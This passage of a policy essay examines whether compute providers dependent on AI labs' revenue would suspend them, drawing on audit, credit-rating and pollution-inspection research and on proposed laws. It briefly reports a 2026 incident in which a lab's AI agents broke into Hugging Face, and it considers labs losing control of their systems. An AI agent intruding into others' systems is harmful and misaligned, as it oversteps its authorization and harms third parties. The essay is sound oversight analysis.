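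Microsoft was in a strong position to do this. OpenAI probably supplied 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and Microsoft could use its money and chips for other products. It also kept OpenAI's existing workloads. Microsoft gave up possible future income, but avoided the risk of being left with debt and empty buildings if OpenAI couldn't pay.

The refusal doesn't seem to have held OpenAI back for long. OpenAI signed its huge contract with Oracle and smaller ones with CoreWeave and others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI made its large new commitment to Azure. If a provider declined to sell a lab more capacity on safety grounds, the lab would probably buy it elsewhere, unless the other providers shared the same concerns.

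### Whether size explains the difference

| Customer and provider | Ground | Notice | What happened | Customer's likely share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, Amazon, 2021 | Posts encouraging violence | About 30 hours | Offline for five weeks | Under 0.01% of AWS |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft, 2025 | Mass surveillance | Unpublished, but seven weeks after the press reports | Lost some services, reportedly after moving its data | Probably under 0.04% |
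| OpenAI, Microsoft, 2024–25 | Provider's finances | Agreed changes to the contract | Bought capacity elsewhere | 2–3% in 2024 |
| Anthropic, three clouds, March 2026 | Pentagon designation | None for contractors | Claude stayed on sale outside defence work | Under 13% of AWS |
| OpenAI, several providers, July 2026 | Break-ins by its agents | None known | No known action by providers | About 11% of Microsoft in the September quarter |

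The sums at stake could explain the pattern. By the reasoning of the two-step game, AWS would have gained from dropping Parler if keeping it had put more than about 0.008 per cent of AWS's other revenue at risk, which almost any public anger could do. Microsoft would have gained from dropping OpenAI in the September quarter only if keeping it had put more than 12 per cent of Microsoft's other revenue at risk, assuming Microsoft found no other customer for the machines.

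The customers who lost service were small, but that is weak evidence about providers' motives. A large cloud has millions of small customers and only a few that pay billions, so nearly everyone it cuts off will be small whatever its motives. How often large customers keep their service after serious misconduct would be better evidence, but there are very few cases. Google and Meta own most of the machines they use, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only labs involved in the 2026 break-ins that rely mainly on outside providers.

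Two cases are too few to tell whether providers give large customers special treatment or are reluctant to cut anyone off. If providers cut off half of all customers after an incident this serious, regardless of size, and the two decisions were independent, there would still be a 25 per cent chance that both labs kept their service. If providers cut off only a tenth, the chance would be 81 per cent.

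The cases also differ in ways unrelated to revenue. Parler's users were still posting threats when AWS acted, and AWS didn't believe Parler could stop them. The Israeli unit was running its surveillance programme deliberately. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and the attack was over before anyone traced it. OpenAI then identified itself as the source, worked with the victim and paused some of its training. A provider that cared only about preventing harm might well have given OpenAI another chance.

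Public pressure also differed. AWS dropped Parler after Apple and Google had already done so, and Microsoft's staff had protested for months about its work for the Israeli military. No known campaign of similar size has asked OpenAI's providers to cut it off, and most of the pressure after July fell on OpenAI itself.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation. American law gives hosting companies broad protection from liability for what users post, so AWS probably faced little risk of losing a lawsuit over Parler's content. A provider whose machines had run an attack on another company might have faced more legal risk. If legal risk were the main influence, OpenAI's providers should have been quicker to act than AWS was.

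Providers with little at stake were just as quiet after the July attack, which is the strongest evidence against a purely financial explanation. Google has sold capacity to OpenAI but earns far less from it than Microsoft does, and Amazon's large contract with OpenAI had only recently begun. Neither is known to have acted or spoken up. However, Google and Amazon may have hoped for more business from OpenAI, or may not have hosted the agents involved.

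So the incidents of 2026 don't show that dependence stopped a provider from acting, but they do suggest that nobody should count on a compute provider to step in after a lab's AI system causes harm. The labs made the known decisions to pause after the break-ins, and a government order led to the suspension in June. Losing either of the two customers that were cut off would not have shown up in the provider's accounts.

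A better test would be a case where a lab kept running a dangerous system after a public incident, and its cloud providers had a clear right to suspend it. If a provider that earned little from the lab suspended it and one that depended on the lab's revenue did not, that would be much stronger evidence that money explained the difference.

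## Whether rules could let a dependent provider refuse

A provider that would lose money by cutting off a lab might still do it if the law required it. No known American or EU law requires compute providers to stop serving a lab because its AI systems are dangerous, so there is no direct evidence of how well such a law would work. There is indirect evidence from auditors, credit-rating agencies and pollution inspectors, who have long had to judge the companies that pay them. Researchers have measured how much that money affects their judgement.

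### Auditors and their biggest clients

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays the bill. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) explained why this gives the client power. An auditor spends heavily in the first year learning a new client's business. After that, it can do the job more cheaply than a rival and earns a profit that it would lose if the client left. A client that wants a problem overlooked can therefore threaten to leave.

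DeAngelo answered that an auditor caught doing such a favour could lose its other clients too. Suppose all its clients are equally valuable, and a favour to one has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered and driving away the rest. The auditor then has more to lose than to gain if it has more than five other clients. DeAngelo concluded that big audit firms should be more independent than small ones. The larger provider's threat in the two-step game was credible for much the same reason.

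*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested whether auditors went easy on important clients. It looked at individual offices of the five biggest American audit firms, because the local office deals with the client and signs the report. No client made up more than 0.2 per cent of a firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client made up about 8 per cent of an office's.

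Their sample covered 6,747 companies in the 1996 financial year. For the 2,439 that had made a loss or were running short of cash, they checked whether the auditor had issued a "going concern" warning that the company might not survive another year. Clients hate these warnings and often change auditors after getting one. If dependence made auditors lenient, an office's biggest clients should have received fewer warnings.

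When a client's share of an audit office's business was 10 percentage points higher, its odds of receiving a warning from its auditor were about 13 per cent higher, after allowing for the client's size and financial health, though this result was only borderline significant. In a larger group of 4,952 companies, important clients also had a little less freedom to adjust their reported profits through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a big client brings larger lawsuits and worse publicity.

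The study probably understates how dependent some offices were. It estimated each client's share of an office's business from the logarithm of the client's sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. If an office has one client with $1 billion of sales and nine with $10 million each, the big client makes up 14 per cent of the office's business by this measure, although it has 92 per cent of the sales. Its true share of the fees would lie in between. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many clients an office had, and is less useful for detecting dependence on one giant client.

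Enron, an energy company, was a giant client of that kind for its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly 0.6 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and the firm collapsed in 2002 after Enron's failure. Andersen had thousands of other clients to lose, as DeAngelo's theory requires, but the people who signed Enron's accounts worked in Houston, the office that depended most on Enron. Likewise, if Azure's managers decide whether to refuse service to OpenAI, its share of Azure's revenue, about a quarter, may matter more than its 11 per cent share of Microsoft's.

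### Rating agencies and their biggest issuers

Credit-rating agencies grade the risk of bonds for investors. The bank that issues the bonds pays for the rating, typically only if the agency publishes it. A bank that expects a poor rating can hire another agency.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied bond deals backed by mortgages and other loans, issued between 1999 and 2011. Issuers divide each deal into slices with different ratings. Efing and Hau converted each rating into the extra interest that investors normally demanded for it, then averaged this across the deal, weighting each slice by its size. A lower score means a better rating. A deal would score 0.64 if 80 per cent of it carried 0.3 percentage points of extra interest and the other 20 per cent carried 2 points.

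Complete data were available for 672 deals, which gave 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. An increase of one standard deviation in that business improved the score by 41 per cent of the average, after allowing for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and fixed differences between issuers. The effect was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when a default was less likely to expose a generous rating.

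This doesn't fully prove that agencies were doing favours, because some issuers may have chosen agencies whose methods happened to suit their bonds and then kept using them. But investors seem to have suspected favours too. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that buyers demanded higher interest on mortgage bonds from large issuers than on similar bonds from small ones.

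Compute providers are more like the rating agencies than the auditors in Reynolds and Francis's sample. A few large customers deal repeatedly with the same few suppliers, and outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a lab's new model is safe.

The EU tightened its rules for rating agencies between 2009 and 2013. Central Banking's *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds* describes research that compared 12,469 bond tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. The agencies seem to have stopped adjusting their ratings to please issuers, but the rules did less to stop issuers from rejecting a rating they disliked and using a more favorable one from another agency. A lab could shop around for a lenient compute provider in the same way.

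### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

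The reports were mostly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59 per cent did. They reported that nearly three-quarters of factories were just below the limit, when only 19 per cent were. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

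The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better hiring doesn't explain the improvement. The factories then cut their pollution by 28 per cent, according to Duflo and colleagues, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

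The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat measurements mattered most. More accurate reports would also have mattered much less if the regulator hadn't been willing to use its powers. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10 per cent of the factories for some period.

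Gujarat's auditors had a legal duty to report pollution, but that didn't make them honest while the factories they audited chose and paid them. A law that only required compute providers to report or refuse dangerous customers could fail in the same way.

### The 15 per cent limits

Auditors also face limits on how much they can earn from one client. The strictest apply to clients of particular public interest, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. IESBA, the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, tightened its limits in *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). The European Union set its limits in *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014).

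| Rule | Share of the auditor's fees from one client | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| International code | Over 15% for two years running | The firm considers having an outside accountant review the audit, and tells the client's board |
| International code | Over 15% for five years running | The firm stops after the fifth year's audit, unless the public interest requires it to stay |
| EU regulation | Over 15% for three years running | The firm tells the client's audit committee, which considers an outside review |
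| EU regulation | Still over 15% after that | The committee decides whether the firm can stay, for at most two more years |

According to the *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024) from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, staying on after the fifth year requires a "compelling reason" related to the public interest. British rules also have exceptions. A new audit firm can exceed 15 per cent for up to two years with some smaller clients, because it needs time to build a client base, according to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*.

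CoreWeave, Nebius and SpaceX each got 30 to 35 per cent of their revenue from their largest customer in the September 2026 quarter, well above the 15 per cent threshold. Microsoft as a whole was below the threshold, though Azure alone was above it. Judging by Anthropic's own spending, Amazon's cloud business was below it and Google's probably was too.

The time limits would make the rules slow to apply. SpaceX only began renting to Anthropic in May 2026, so it wouldn't complete three full years above the limit until the end of 2029, after the current contracts are due to end. CoreWeave has probably had one customer above 15 per cent in each year since 2024, but that customer is most likely Microsoft.

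Some providers would find a 15 per cent limit extremely hard to meet. At the full contract rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. To keep that to 15 per cent, SpaceX would need revenue of $248 billion a year, more than four times its September rate. CoreWeave would have to double its revenue without selling anything more to its largest customer. The limit would push labs towards the biggest clouds, which would depend less on the labs for revenue but also own shares in them and sell competing models.

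The comparison with auditors has other problems. Investors pay attention to an audit because they expect the auditor to be honest, so an audit from a firm known for doing favours is worth little. A cloud provider sells computing power, which works equally well whatever the customer does with it. Auditors also have a right to see the client's books, while cloud contracts mostly forbid the provider to look at a lab's data. An auditor that drops a client loses a fee, but a cloud provider that drops a lab loses revenue and still has to pay for its chips and the building that houses them.

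The limits are still useful as a warning sign. Regulators could require a provider to disclose when a lab accounts for more than 15 per cent of the provider's revenue, and then have someone else check the lab instead of relying on the provider's judgement. The lab could keep its cloud capacity during these checks.

### Proposals to use compute providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose rules for American compute providers modeled on those for banks, which must verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. Providers would do something similar for any customer using enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government would set that threshold and adjust it as the technology changed. Egan and Heim consider renting easier to control than chip sales, because a provider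 can suspend access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records for the government, verifying what customers claim about their work, and acting against customers who break the rules. The proposal relies largely on usage data that providers already have.

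A reporting threshold would be fairly easy to apply to a big training run. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI provisionally set one at 10²⁶ calculations. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would use about three times that. The provider could report the run without reading any of the lab's data.

Both proposals would put legal obligations on providers, so neither depends on a provider volunteering to give up revenue. Keeping records would cost a provider very little, even if one lab supplied half its income, but cutting off a lab that broke the rules would cost the provider as much as cutting it off for any other reason.

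### What has become law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department order providers to restrict or close accounts belonging to particular foreign customers, or to customers in particular countries.

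The rule would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the legal basis for the reporting on AI models. A 2021 order still supported the identity checks. The department is not known to have issued a final rule.

California came closer to giving providers a role in stopping a lab. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies renting out large computing clusters to identify customers big enough to train a frontier model and to be able to shut down all the resources such a customer was using. The bill did not specify when a provider should use that ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

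He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. It dropped the duties on compute providers but requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act also puts its main duties on developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. The government could then bar providers from renting to certain foreign customers, but providers could still rent to an American lab.

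| Measure | What it asks of compute providers | Covers their service to OpenAI and Anthropic? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report some of their training runs | No | Proposed, no final rule known |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Identify very large customers and be able to shut them down | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Nothing, as its safety duties fall on developers | No | In force since January 2026 |
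| Remote Access Security Act | Follow export controls when foreigners use chips remotely | No | Passed by the House, no Senate vote known |

### How a legal duty changes the choice

In the two-step game, cutting off the lab would cost the smaller provider $1.5 billion more than it gained. A legal duty to do so would add a penalty for continuing to serve the lab, while leaving that loss unchanged. If the regulator were certain to catch a violation, a penalty of just over $1.5 billion would be enough to make cutting off the lab the less costly choice.

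If the regulator had only a one-in-five chance of catching the provider, the penalty would have to exceed $7.5 billion, almost twice the provider's annual revenue, and the provider might go bankrupt before paying. But only a few companies run clusters big enough for a frontier lab, compared with the hundreds of factories Gujarat had to check. A regulator could afford to inspect all of these companies, perhaps with a levy on the industry. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, so even a 0.1 per cent levy on that would raise $40 million a year for independent inspectors.

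The duty would also protect the provider if the lab sued for breach of contract. American courts generally excuse a company from a contract if a government order prevents it from performing. A statute could make this protection explicit, just as US law already bars customers from suing banks for reporting them to the government. The protection would matter a lot to Amazon or Google, whose contracts with Anthropic appear to allow termination only for a serious breach.

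A duty on every provider would also stop rivals from taking the customer. In the example, proceeding with the unsafe work was worth $1.5 billion to the lab, and a cut-off would have cost it $3 billion. If another provider could take over quickly enough to reduce that cost to $1 billion, the lab would proceed even if it was certain to lose its present provider. If no other provider could legally take it on, the lab would face the full $3 billion loss. The provider would also have less reason to fear looking unreliable to its other customers, since every competitor would have had to do the same.

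Providers do obey clear legal duties, and sometimes they overcomply. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara went to court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft soon restored the services. Nayara was a small customer, so Microsoft had little revenue at stake, but the published sanctions list also meant that Microsoft didn't need to judge for itself whether the company was dangerous.

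A law that required providers to refuse to serve any lab they considered unsafe would have much less effect, because a provider that needed the revenue could decide that the lab was safe. Like a voluntary commitment, the law would need a clear trigger, such as an official notice.

### Objections

Dependent providers would have good reason to lobby against such a law or its enforcement. Microsoft's court brief against the Pentagon made reasonable arguments, but it also showed that a cloud company will openly oppose the government to protect a lab's products. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they would also have reason to resist a rule that might shut it down.

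Providers might also report late or make little effort to find problems. Some banks still fail badly at similar duties after decades of practice. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and paid about $3 billion after leaving 92 per cent of its transactions by volume unmonitored for six years. It was mainly trying to save money on compliance. A provider that feared losing a customer worth a third of its revenue would have a stronger reason not to look for problems.

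Even a prompt report might come too late. The Commerce Department's proposal gave providers 15 days to report a foreign training run. That is soon enough for a three-month run, but the July attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

A regulator might be afraid to act if a cut-off could bankrupt a heavily indebted provider such as CoreWeave or Oracle. Prosecuting large banks has raised a similar concern. After HSBC admitted in 2012 to failures that let drug cartels launder money, it paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. A few months later, the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them could hurt the economy, though he subsequently insisted that none was above the law. The accountants' public-interest exception creates a similar problem, because a regulator is most likely to use it for the most important clients.

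Governments could reduce this fear by setting up a public fund in advance to guarantee a provider's loan payments during an ordered suspension. Half of the smaller provider's $2 billion loss in the example came from trouble with its lenders, so with a guarantee it would lose much less and the regulator would have less reason to hesitate. Taxpayers would then bear some of the risk of a private company's dependence on one customer, so the fund should probably charge dependent providers more.

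A duty on companies that rent out data centres would also miss the labs that own theirs, such as Google and Meta. If SpaceX rented part of a site to Anthropic and trained Grok on the rest, the duty would cover Anthropic's training but not SpaceX's. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rules to everyone who runs a large cluster, but a lab that runs its own cluster could hardly act as an independent check on itself.

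Finally, a government could misuse the power to order every provider to cut off a lab. That power would have made the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 much more effective. A law granting it would need to define danger narrowly and provide for quick court review, even though review could delay a justified order.

### Refuse, report or obey an order

These problems affect the possible legal duties differently.

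| | Provider must refuse | Provider must report | Government orders the lab to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the danger | Provider | Regulator | Regulator |
| Likely cost to the provider | The lab's payments | Small, unless the lab leaves | Small while the lab keeps paying |
| Labs with their own data centres | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Main weakness | Provider may decide nothing is wrong | Reports may be late or incomplete | Lab may not obey, or may be unable to stop its system |

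A duty to refuse service is the most demanding kind of rule for a dependent provider. The provider has to identify the danger, accept the loss of revenue and defend its decision, all with very little information about the lab's work.

A duty to report is easier to follow because it costs so little. The lab might still punish a provider for reporting it, but if every provider had to send the same figures, the lab would gain nothing by switching to another. Gujarat's experience suggests that the regulator should check those figures independently. Otherwise, a provider might report a run as just under the threshold, or record one large run as several small ones. The regulator could find a big discrepancy fairly easily from electricity bills and chip deliveries.

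A direct order to the lab does most to avoid the dependence problem, because the provider doesn't have to choose between safety and its largest customer. Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab ordered to stop a training run still owes its provider the full rent, so the lab bears most of the cost. It can use the machines for something else, as Anthropic could after the export-control order of June 2026.

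Providers would still matter if a lab refused to obey or had lost control of its system. A regulator could then order them to switch off the machines, as Gujarat's regulator had utilities disconnected at the most polluting factories. A compute provider following such an order would not have to judge the lab, just as the electricity company did not have to measure the smoke. But it would need to know which machines to stop and how to stop them without shutting down its other customers. A lab like Anthropic has several main suppliers, so the regulator would also have to reach all of them at about the same time, or the lab could move the work to one that was still running.
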